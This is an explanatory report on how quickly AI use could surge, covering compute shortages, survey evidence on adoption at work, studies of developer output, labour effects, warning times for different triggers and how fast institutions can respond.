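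If it moved half of its training and research capacity to paying customers, their share would rise from 27% to 60%, or 2.2-fold. After a tenfold surge, demand would then be 4.5 times capacity. At the assumed rates of growth in capacity and efficiency, closing that gap would take nine months instead of 14. The real gain might be smaller because the largest models run best on the newest systems, and some of the chips used for training are older.

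Companies have already moved capacity in this way. OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, partly to free computing power for coding and business products. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre that Elon Musk's xAI had built to train its own models. According to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the deal would give it access to over 220,000 GPUs within the month. Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits and ended the peak-hour reduction for its individual subscribers. Restrictions that began in March therefore ended once Anthropic found chips that another company had already installed.

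A company that stops training risks having a worse model than its rivals next year. As thezvi reads its filing, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to competitors unless it can use AI to improve AI, which also takes computing power. It would probably move chips from training to serving customers for a few weeks to meet a surge, or for longer if the new customers paid enough, but it is unlikely to give up training for a year.

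### Does a shortage turn a jump into a ramp?

The shortage of early 2026 didn't prevent a surge. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in each of the first two quarters, when its outages were worst and its limits strictest. But the company says demand consistently exceeded its capacity, so revenue might otherwise have grown even faster. The calculation suggests that a tenfold rise in agent use would start quickly, as companies move chips and ration free users, and then continue more slowly for roughly a year or more. Companies could serve a surge in light chat use almost immediately.

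Whether a surge can be served depends largely on how much spare capacity there is when it starts, and by late November 2026 there were signs that spare capacity was growing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天* reports that an executive interviewed by The Information said some multi-year rents had fallen by 30% to 40%. SpaceX, which rents out chips from its data centres, cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about \$15 an hour to between \$10 and \$12.

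The evidence for a general glut is weak. New Street Research, quoted in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt*, thinks SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices close to what large customers already paid. Musk said large, tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026), though his company rents them out. TechCrunch found that the main rental indices were fairly stable and suggested that the chips might be poorly distributed, since some start-ups were subletting capacity they had rented and didn't need. DeepSeek was turning away free users in the same month.

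Spare capacity could still become common. The McKinsey Global Institute warned in September 2026 that investment in AI infrastructure might outpace demand, The Tribune reports. Spare capacity would be bad for whoever paid for the chips, but it would let the next trigger take effect much faster than the agent boom of early 2026 could.

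## Do surges in sign-ups turn into deep economic use?

A surge in AI use can fill data centres without changing how most people work. From early 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about 30-fold. Over roughly the same period, the share of American working hours in which people used generative AI rose by only about half, from 4.1% to 6.3%, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*.

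Sign-ups for AI affect the economy only after several more steps. At an insurance company, for example, a clerk might try a chatbot once (first use) and then use it every week (regular use). The company might later rely on AI to assess claims (use in core work), remove layers of review that AI has made unnecessary (redesigned work), and settle more claims with the same staff (changed output).

### Where most users stop

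No survey follows the same people through all five steps, so the best figures come from different groups. For workers, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) use a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The Tribune reports on a 2026 survey of organisations by the consulting firm McKinsey. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a survey in which the bank Goldman Sachs questioned 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small-business owners.

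| Step | Latest figure | Who answered | What they were asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 45% | American workers, second quarter of 2026 (Bick and colleagues) | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" |
| Regular use | 39% | The same survey (The FRED Blog) | Use for work in the past week |
| Use in core work | 15% | Goldman Sachs graduates, August 2026 (The Tribune) | Full integration of AI into core operations |
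| Redesigned work | About a quarter | Organisations outside a small group of high performers, 2026 (The Tribune) | Workflows redesigned around AI |
| Changed output | About 10% | Executives in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | Any effect of AI on their firm's jobs or productivity in three years |

The biggest drop comes between using AI often and building the business around it, so getting people to come back doesn't seem to be the main problem. About 87% of workers who use AI for their job had used it in the past week. Among the Goldman Sachs graduates who use AI, 63% use it daily, but only 18% use agents and 73% spend less than \$100 a month, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses*.

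### Why one survey finds 25% of firms and another 89%

The U.S. Census Bureau asks a sample of about 200,000 businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% said they did, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. McKinsey's figure for 2026 is 89%.

Much of the difference comes from firm size. In an earlier McKinsey survey, 42% of respondents worked for firms with annual revenue above \$500 million (Malik, *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America*, 2025), while the Census Bureau counts a two-person shop the same as a bank. Suppose a town has 95 shops with five employees each and five firms with 500 each. If all five large firms and ten of the shops use AI, only 15% of businesses use it, but those businesses employ 86% of the town's workers. In the Census Bureau's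 data for the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when weighted by employment (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7% were using AI by October 2026 (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026).

A change in survey wording can also make AI use appear to jump. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the Census Bureau asked until November 2025 whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services, and now asks about use in any business function. A bakery that used AI only to write advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The reported rate was about 9% at the end of June 2025 and nearly doubled in under five months, which anyone who overlooked the new wording would read as growth in use.

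Some surveys also reach people who are unusually interested in technology. Goldman Sachs found that 86% of its graduates used AI, and the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says 66% of small businesses use it, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*. The Census Bureau's sample is more representative, but Malik reports that only about 16% of the businesses it contacts answer the AI questions.

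Managers may also be unaware of some of their staff's AI use. In the Census data for the winter of 2025–26, firms employing 41% of workers said that at least some of their workers used AI in their tasks. The worker survey found that about 41% of all workers were using AI at that time. If both figures were right and covered the same workforce, every employee of those firms would have to be using AI, and nobody elsewhere could be. More likely, many people use AI without their employer reporting it, although the worker survey also covers public employees. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found that about 40% of Danish workers in exposed occupations had used a chatbot at work even where their employer neither encouraged it nor provided tools or training.

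The Census Bureau's figures, which are more useful for the trend than for the exact level, show no surge in AI use among firms in early 2026. At the end of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months. In the second quarter of 2026, just over 21% were using it, according to a US government working paper that TechInformed describes. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in each of the two quarters in between, so much of that growth must have come from heavier use by firms that had already adopted AI.

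### Hours of use and hours saved

The figures for working hours are rough. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (2026), Bick and colleagues explain that workers report their AI use in ranges, such as one to four hours a day. Someone who picks that range for all five days of a 40-hour week used AI for 5 to 20 hours. The researchers take the midpoint, 12.5 hours, or 31% of the week.

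Published estimates for all workers fell from 5.7% in August 2025, cited by The National, to 5.2% in January and February 2026, cited by TechInformed, then rose to 6.3% in the second quarter. The dip may be sampling noise. These figures leave out most of the time agents spend working alone.

Workers who used AI also estimated how much longer their work would have taken without it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (2026), the estimated savings rose from 1.4% of all working hours at the end of 2024 to 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026. That is about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users. If people turned every saved minute into equally valuable work, the increase over those 18 months would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, which would be hard to distinguish from normal variation in national statistics. The estimates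 might also be wrong, since people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them, as the developers in METR's trial did.

### How much extra code reaches users?

Software is the best place to look for changed output because developers' tools record each stage of their work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using Microsoft's records and public data to identify when each adopted AI tools. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

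The effects below are for developers who adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Output after adoption, relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
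| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the work that people still do at later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They model each stage as combining AI's output with human effort and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25. This means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If $X$ is the amount of code, $H$ the human effort and both start at 1 with equal weights (an assumption for illustration), finished output is

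$$Y=\left(\tfrac12X^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

Doubling both code and human effort doubles output. Doubling the code alone raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

The number of new applications has risen sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store since mid-2025, and more modestly on Google Play. But total use of new applications in their first three months did not rise in any of these stores or on the download site SourceForge, and a growing share of them failed to find even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra applications are poor or people need longer to discover them. Their data also leave out most software that firms write for their own use, where the benefits could be larger.

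*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The firm paid for AI tools and did not limit their use. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2.

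AI probably accounts for only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and removed company-wide trends by using coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed. This lowers their main estimate to 1.46 times the output before adoption. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain accumulated with use. But developers who were getting more done for other reasons may also have used AI more. Two stricter methods compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI. They give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither of which is clearly distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows over time.

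Token use was a particularly poor guide to output at this firm. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold per developer, from \$42 to \$856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. The pull requests also got larger, and more of them added features or fixed bugs, so developers weren't just splitting up the same work to meet the target. Nobody measured the extra code's value to customers.

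The extra work also overloaded reviewers. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but problems such as code that is hard to maintain might take longer to appear.

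### Pay and jobs

The strongest evidence on pay comes from Denmark. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to chatbots, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They linked the answers to monthly payroll records and compared how adopters' and non-adopters' earnings and hours changed after ChatGPT's launch.

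The average effects were close to zero, and the data rule out effects larger than 2%. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day. But some users' work did change. About 17% of chatbot users at workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on new tasks because of them, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% of users elsewhere. Adopters were also more likely to change occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to affect the average.

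The payroll records end in December 2024, before Claude Code was available, so the study can't measure the effects of agents since then. It does cast doubt on the idea that chatbot adoption caused the decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in Denmark, but it didn't come from the firms that had adopted chatbots.

Newer surveys of employers also find few job losses. In the Census data for the winter of 2025–26, 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced employment. Among the Goldman Sachs graduates who used AI in August 2026, 6% had cut jobs because of it and 5% had added some. Firms may be adjusting in less visible ways. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports a survey in which small-business owners were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire as to have laid someone off.

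### The J-curve and electrification

Economists have a possible explanation for wide use with little measured effect. A firm that adopts a major technology also has to train people and redesign its work. These investments take time away from ordinary production, but official statistics mostly don't count the result as output. If $Y$ is the output that statisticians count, $I$ the value of the new skills and procedures, and $L$ the hours worked, then

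$$\text{measured productivity}=\frac{Y}{L},\qquad \text{full productivity}=\frac{Y+I}{L}.$$

Suppose 100 employees produce \$10 million a year. For two years, five of them work on redesigning the business, and output falls to \$9.5 million a year. Then all 100 return to production and make \$11 million a year. Measured productivity falls by 5%, then rises to 10% above its original level. On a graph this looks like the letter J, so economists call it the productivity J-curve.

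Humlum and Vestergaard think Denmark was in the low part of such a curve, with many firms investing in AI before it had much economic effect. The new tasks and training they found fit that explanation. But they found no fall in earnings or hours, and they couldn't measure productivity directly because their data on firms' finances stop in 2022. A flat result could mean that early gains and the cost of reorganising cancelled out, or equally that chatbots had little effect. If the J-curve explanation is right, the firms that reorganised first should later pull ahead of similar firms that didn't, but nobody has yet shown this for AI across an economy. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed expect AI to raise productivity by a modest 1.4% over the next three years.

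The coding studies don't fit the J-curve neatly either. At the company He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose as soon as developers started using AI, without the initial dip the J-curve predicts. They then kept rising, which is consistent with learning. But pull request counts wouldn't show a dip in other work, for example if senior engineers had less time for it because they were setting up the tools.

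Electricity is the usual precedent for the J-curve, because factory owners took about 40 years to redesign their plants around it. Most firms today seem to be at the stage before that redesign, adding AI to their existing processes. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI adoption raised pull requests by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. The estimate for older repositories was only 12%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This difference fits the comparison with electricity, because a new project can be designed around AI from the start, just as a new factory could be around electric motors.

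I don't think electricity's timetable is a good forecast for AI. Factories needed new buildings and wiring, but many offices can change their procedures without replacing equipment. The internet may be a closer comparison. Its economic effects took 10 to 15 years, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint. The article quotes James Landay of Stanford University, who expects organisations to need five to ten years to transform themselves around AI. His estimate is an informed guess, but it fits the evidence better than 40 years or a few months.

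### Why software is ahead

Use has deepened fastest in software. In computer and mathematical occupations, the share of working hours that involved AI rose from 9.7% at the end of 2025, about the same as a year earlier, to 15.1% in the second quarter of 2026. The timing fits the improvement in coding agents in November 2025, though some of the rise may be noise, since the share had previously moved by as much as two percentage points between quarters. In production occupations, such as factory work, Bick and colleagues found no comparable rise. The share there was 3.7% at the end of 2025 and 4.6% six months later, and its swings were larger relative to its level.

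Bick and colleagues found that reported time savings in computing rose much less over the same six months, from 4.2% to 4.8% of hours. So even in software, AI use grew faster than the time people thought it saved them.

AI was also writing a large share of code before the latest agents. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code on GitHub and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. At He and colleagues' firm, which was unusually keen on AI, about 90% of pull requests were labelled as AI-authored by April 2026.

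Part of the gap in AI use between occupations comes from the work itself. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports that about 87% of computer research scientists use generative AI for their job, compared with 7.6% of receptionists and 5.3% of animal caretakers. But a paper of the same name by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that measures of how well AI suits a job explain only about half of the variation in use between workers. People who do similar work often differ in how many tasks they give to AI.

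Developers benefit from automatic tests, and they can also change their own way of working. A developer can hand a whole task to an agent one day and go back to the old method the next. A claims clerk who hands a task to an agent may still have to send the result through three other people who work no faster than before. The clerk then saves a little time, but the larger gain requires managers to change the process.

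Deep use also depends on permission. In early autumn 2026, 27.6% of American health and social-care businesses used AI, a higher share than for businesses overall. But a clinic that uses AI only to write its newsletter counts as a user. When reviewers at He and colleagues' firm couldn't keep up, the firm could let AI take over much of the checking. The developer in Utah's prescription pilot didn't have that option, because the state at first required doctors to review every renewal.

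## How much warning would each trigger give?

A surge in AI use may be several months old before it appears in national surveys, so anyone who wants to prepare needs earlier signs. These could be signs that unused capability has built up, that a trigger is about to bring it into widespread use, or that use has already begun to climb.

Built-up capability is the easiest to see because it accumulates over months or years and AI companies advertise what their systems can do. For example, Anthropic found such a wide gap between feasible and actual use in computing jobs that there would be plenty of unused capability even if its estimates were far off.

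It is much harder to tell that a trigger is near. Many triggers depend on one decision, and the people making it often have good reason to hide it. A company won't tell its rivals about a price cut in advance. Knowing about the decision isn't enough to predict its effect, which depends on adoption thresholds that nobody has measured. OpenAI's staff knew that ChatGPT was about to launch and still expected few users.

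The company selling the service can see a surge within hours of its start, but everyone else has to wait until the company or a researcher publishes usage figures.

### What people could have known

| Rise in use | One year before | Three months before | One week before | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, from 30 November 2022 | GPT-3 on sale to developers | InstructGPT on sale; Meta's free chatbot open in the US | No word of ChatGPT | After five days, by OpenAI |
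| AI Overviews, from May 2024 | Google announces an optional test | Test still running | Test still running | After about five months, by Google |
| DeepSeek R1 in China, from 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek little known | Earlier DeepSeek models on sale | A preview of R1 two months old | After a week, in app-store rankings |
| Coding agents, from about January 2026 | Chat and autocomplete tools | Claude Code on general sale | Opus 4.5 a month old; developers praising it online | February 2026, by Anthropic and by researchers searching GitHub |
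| GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, from 27 July 2026 | Long record of falling prices | Pressure from cheap Chinese models | Both models on sale at full price | Daily, on OpenRouter |
| American telehealth, from 6 March 2020 | Video calls available, but Medicare rarely paid | No public word of the virus | Virus spreading in many countries | July 2020, by the health department |
| Indian mobile wallets, from 8 November 2016 | Wallets in use | No public sign | No public sign | Within days, in the wallet company's records |

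In most of these cases, the technology or something close to it was available a year before the trigger. A week before, there were public signs of the trigger itself in only some cases.

A few people noticed the unused capability, including Altman and a couple of ChatGPT's early testers. But the signs look clearer in hindsight. In August 2022 BlenderBot 3 was a more visible chatbot than anything OpenAI offered, but it didn't lead to widespread use. In spring 2023 Auto-GPT looked like the start of an agent boom, but the boom came more than two years later.

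Independent measurement can be very slow. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) dates the first nationally representative American survey of generative AI use to August 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's launch.

### Estimated warning times

Warning time is the time between the first public sign that a trigger is likely to act and the surge. An asterisk marks an estimate based on a single case.

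| Trigger | Earliest useful sign | Estimated warning time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New interface | The launch | Under a week* | Low |
| Agent tool | Release of the tool | About two months* (OpenClaw) | Low |
| Price collapse | The new price list or a reseller's discount | Under a week* | Low |
| Gain in reliability | Release of a better model, then users' reports | One to two months* | Low |
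| Default placement | A public test or a sales announcement | Up to a year, sometimes none | Medium |
| A rival's move | The rival's launch | Two weeks to four months | Medium for announcements, low for use |
| Crisis | First reports of the danger | Hours to nine weeks | High that it varies, low for any one crisis |
| Change of rules | A published draft | Three to eight months | Medium for the notice, low that use will surge |

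Default placement can give the longest warning because companies often test a feature on volunteers before turning it on for everyone. An employer can skip that step, as the US defence department did when it launched GenAI.mil. A bundled product can also go unused until something else creates demand, as Teams mostly did before the pandemic, so news of the virus was the warning that mattered in March 2020.

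The two crises gave the longest and shortest warnings. Chinese authorities reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, 66 days before Medicare's new rules for telehealth took effect. India's prime minister gave people under four hours before their banknotes stopped being legal tender.

Ordinary rule-making gives much more warning. California's regulator published a draft of its decision on Waymo's San Francisco permit in May 2023 and voted in August. The European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk requirements in November 2025, eight months before the change took effect, though no measured surge in use has followed.

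The reliability estimate applies only to software. After Waymo opened a driverless service to the public, the service took three and a half years to reach 50,000 paid rides a week, so cities had a long time to watch it grow.

### How useful are the indicators?

| Indicator | Delay | Coverage | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark gains under a new scaffold | Days to weeks | Tasks with answers that are easy to check | A large gain on tasks that few people need done |
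| Very heavy users | Months, with no regular series | One company's subscribers | Staff using up tokens because their employer rewards it |
| Developer traces | About two months | Public software projects above a certain size | A burst of new projects about AI agents |
| Token volumes | One day on OpenRouter | Developers who use a marketplace | Models that reason for longer, or one large customer moving in |
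| Price trends | None for list prices | Posted prices, without private discounts | A price cut that only moves customers between sellers |
| Product roadmaps | None: they come before the event | What companies choose to announce | A product that arrives late or never |
| Draft waivers | None: they come before the event | Regulated work | A permission that few people use |
| Chip rental prices | Days to weeks | Rented chips, and none that AI companies own | Demand for training, or a memory shortage |

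Of these indicators, only product roadmaps and draft waivers point directly to a coming trigger. Roadmaps are unreliable, though. Microsoft delayed Recall, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Benchmarks and heavy users mainly show unused capability. Token volumes, developer traces and chip rental prices are better for spotting a surge that has already started.

Token volumes are the fastest of these, but they are easy to misread. In Fradkin's data, daily use on OpenRouter rose from about 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion between January and April 2025, which would have triggered an alarm set for a tripling of use. But daily spending rose only about 2.4-fold, from \$85,000 to just over \$200,000, and OpenRouter was a small part of the market. Fradkin also finds that use of a new model typically jumps and then settles within a few weeks, so a two-week rise could be little more than people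 trying the model out.

OpenRouter can occasionally provide an early sign of a coming release. In April 2025, developers there were using a model called Optimus Alpha, which Fradkin identifies as an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Its appearance gave only days of warning before OpenAI announced GPT-4.1.

Developer traces take longer to collect but show use in real projects. Robbes and colleagues gathered their second set of data in early April 2026 and published the analysis on 8 June. Even among the new projects with signs of an agent in their files, about a fifth had no commits that the researchers could attribute to AI. Some of those projects' developers probably hide their AI use, so a change in what developers disclose could look like a change in adoption.

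False alarms are a serious problem because surges are rare. Suppose a surge starts in one month in 24, and an indicator catches 80% of surges but also goes off in 10% of quiet months. Over 20 years, it would give eight correct alarms and 23 false ones. If officials acted only when two such indicators went off in the same month, and the indicators' errors were independent, they would get about six correct alarms and two false ones.

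That supports the advice in RAND's review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, to combine several imperfect signals and update them continuously. The review warns that annual assessments would be too slow if AI advances as quickly as some people expect. But the signals' errors often won't be independent. If a popular model starts reasoning for longer, token volumes and chip rental prices could both rise without any more work getting done.

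### Why tipping-point statistics miss outside shocks

Ecologists and climate scientists have identified statistical signs that a system is about to tip. The best known is critical slowing down, in which a system near a tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances.

Granovetter's crowd shows how it works. Let $r^*$ be the share of people who are rioting once the crowd has settled down. If a few more join on impulse, the surplus $x$ changes roughly as

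$$x_{t+1}=\varphi x_t+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varphi=F'(r^*),$$

where $F'(r^*)$ is the slope of the threshold curve at that point and $\varepsilon_t$ is a new random disturbance. If $\varphi$ is 0.2, four fifths of the surplus has gone by the next round. As $\varphi$ approaches 1, each disturbance lingers, so successive observations look more alike. The fluctuations also get larger, because their variance is

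$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varphi^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the disturbances. With a $\varphi$ of 0.9 the fluctuations have more than five times the variance of the disturbances, and with 0.99 about fifty times.

In Granovetter's example with an average threshold of 25 people, $\varphi$ is 0.21 when the standard deviation of the thresholds is 10. It rises to 0.39 at 11 and 0.72 at 12, and reaches 1 at about 12.2, where nearly everyone joins in. If the spread of thresholds grew slowly, a careful observer could predict the riot, though most of the change in $\varphi$ would happen near the end.

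If the standard deviation stays at 10 and an outside push brings in 15% of the crowd, nearly everyone follows. But $\varphi$ gave no warning of the push. It was 0.21 both the day before and the year before, because it measures only how the crowd recovers from small disturbances. Similarly, wallet payments in the week before India withdrew its banknotes could not have shown any sign of the withdrawal, because shopkeepers didn't know about it.

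Roman and Bertolotti make a similar distinction between causes inside a market, such as herding and over-optimism, and external ones, such as pandemics, natural disasters and wars. Tipping-point statistics might give warning only of internal causes, such as firms gradually becoming more willing to copy each other. They can't predict a launch date, a price cut or an epidemic.

The available data on AI use are also too sparse to distinguish a stable market from one approaching a tipping point. The series by Bick and colleagues on use at work had only eight quarterly observations by August 2026, so an estimate of $\varphi$ near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.3. Steady growth also makes each figure resemble the last, which looks like critical slowing down.

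### How well have forecasters done?

Forecasters in research studies have often underestimated AI progress. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions). On four AI questions that have since been settled, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

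The forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost \$3.50 to \$4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost \$7.50. Across all 38 settled questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and another that extended the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen.

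Those simple rules would fail when a surge began. Someone who extended Anthropic's growth rate from the last quarter of 2025 would have predicted revenue of \$4.2 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Actual revenue was \$11.6 billion.

Forecasts made at the end of 2024 were much more accurate about capability than about commercial success. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter, who tended to expect rapid AI progress. Their median forecast for the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined run-rate revenue of \$16 billion by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was \$30.4 billion. One participant, who reviewed their own forecasts on the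 blog Planned Obsolescence, had also forecast revenue much too low, and benchmark scores somewhat too high.

Around 40% of the error came from one indicator that was four months out of date, and the rest came from unexpectedly fast growth. The survey gave people a starting figure of \$4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from that August. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies had already reached about \$6.4 billion by December. If the forecasters had applied the same growth to that figure, they would have predicted about \$22 billion.

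The Forecasting Research Institute has been running a larger exercise since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, with superforecasters answering the same questions for comparison. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked how long a task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, as measured by METR. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

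The panel's record on adoption is harder to judge. In 2025 the experts predicted that generative AI would assist 4% of American working hours that year, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030, according to *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027*, a page from a play-money prediction market. The 2025 forecast was probably too low, since one estimate put the share at 5.7% that August. The 2027 forecast looks better. At the pace shown in The FRED Blog's figures, the share would rise from 6.3% in mid-2026 to about 8% at the end of 2027 but only 12% at the end of 2030, so growth would have to speed up to meet the experts' 2030 forecast.

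A median can also leave out the possibility that matters most for preparation. In the prediction market, the most likely range for 2027 was 5% to 10% of working hours, but traders put the chance of a share above 15% at more than a quarter. The market was small, so those odds are weak evidence. Still, a government would need to prepare differently for 8% and 20%, and no forecaster has a good enough record to rule out 20%.

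### Can institutions respond in time?

New legislation takes far longer than any of the estimated warning times. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. ChatGPT launched in between, and legislators added requirements for general-purpose AI models, which began to apply in August 2025, 32 months after the launch. The requirements for high-risk systems are now due to apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal.

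A narrow audit requirement can also take a long time to reach enforcement. In November 2021 New York's city council passed a law requiring employers to get an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools before using them. The city began enforcing it 20 months later, in July 2023. Although the law covered only one use of AI in one city, officials still had to settle what counted as an automated tool and who could audit it.

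Companies can act much faster when a simple limit is enough than when they have to redesign a product. Ten days after presenting its Bing chatbot in February 2023, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns to stop the erratic behaviour in long ones. Microsoft made its Recall feature optional within three weeks of announcing it, but did not release it generally until almost a year after the announcement.

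Governments can be quick too if they already have the power they need. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the accident in San Francisco. In March 2020 the US Congress took only days to pass a bill that let the health department relax Medicare's telehealth rules, but Medicare already had a payment system for remote appointments and only had to widen it.

Even a fast institution loses time waiting for data. Suppose use of a new AI agent starts doubling every month on 1 April 2026. By 4 August, when the American survey figures for the second quarter were available, use would have grown about 17-fold. The figures would reflect only what people were doing when they answered the survey.

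Some decisions can wait for such figures. The RAND review suggests that governments adjust workforce policy after observing changes in jobs and productivity, but base security measures on what AI systems can do. It also recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects that take people several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research.

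Both of those examples concern capability, so neither would detect a surge in the use of existing systems. An equivalent for use might be a rule, agreed beforehand, requiring extra incident reporting once a company's agents exceed a set number of active users. A regulator could then respond within days if the law also required the company to report its user numbers promptly.
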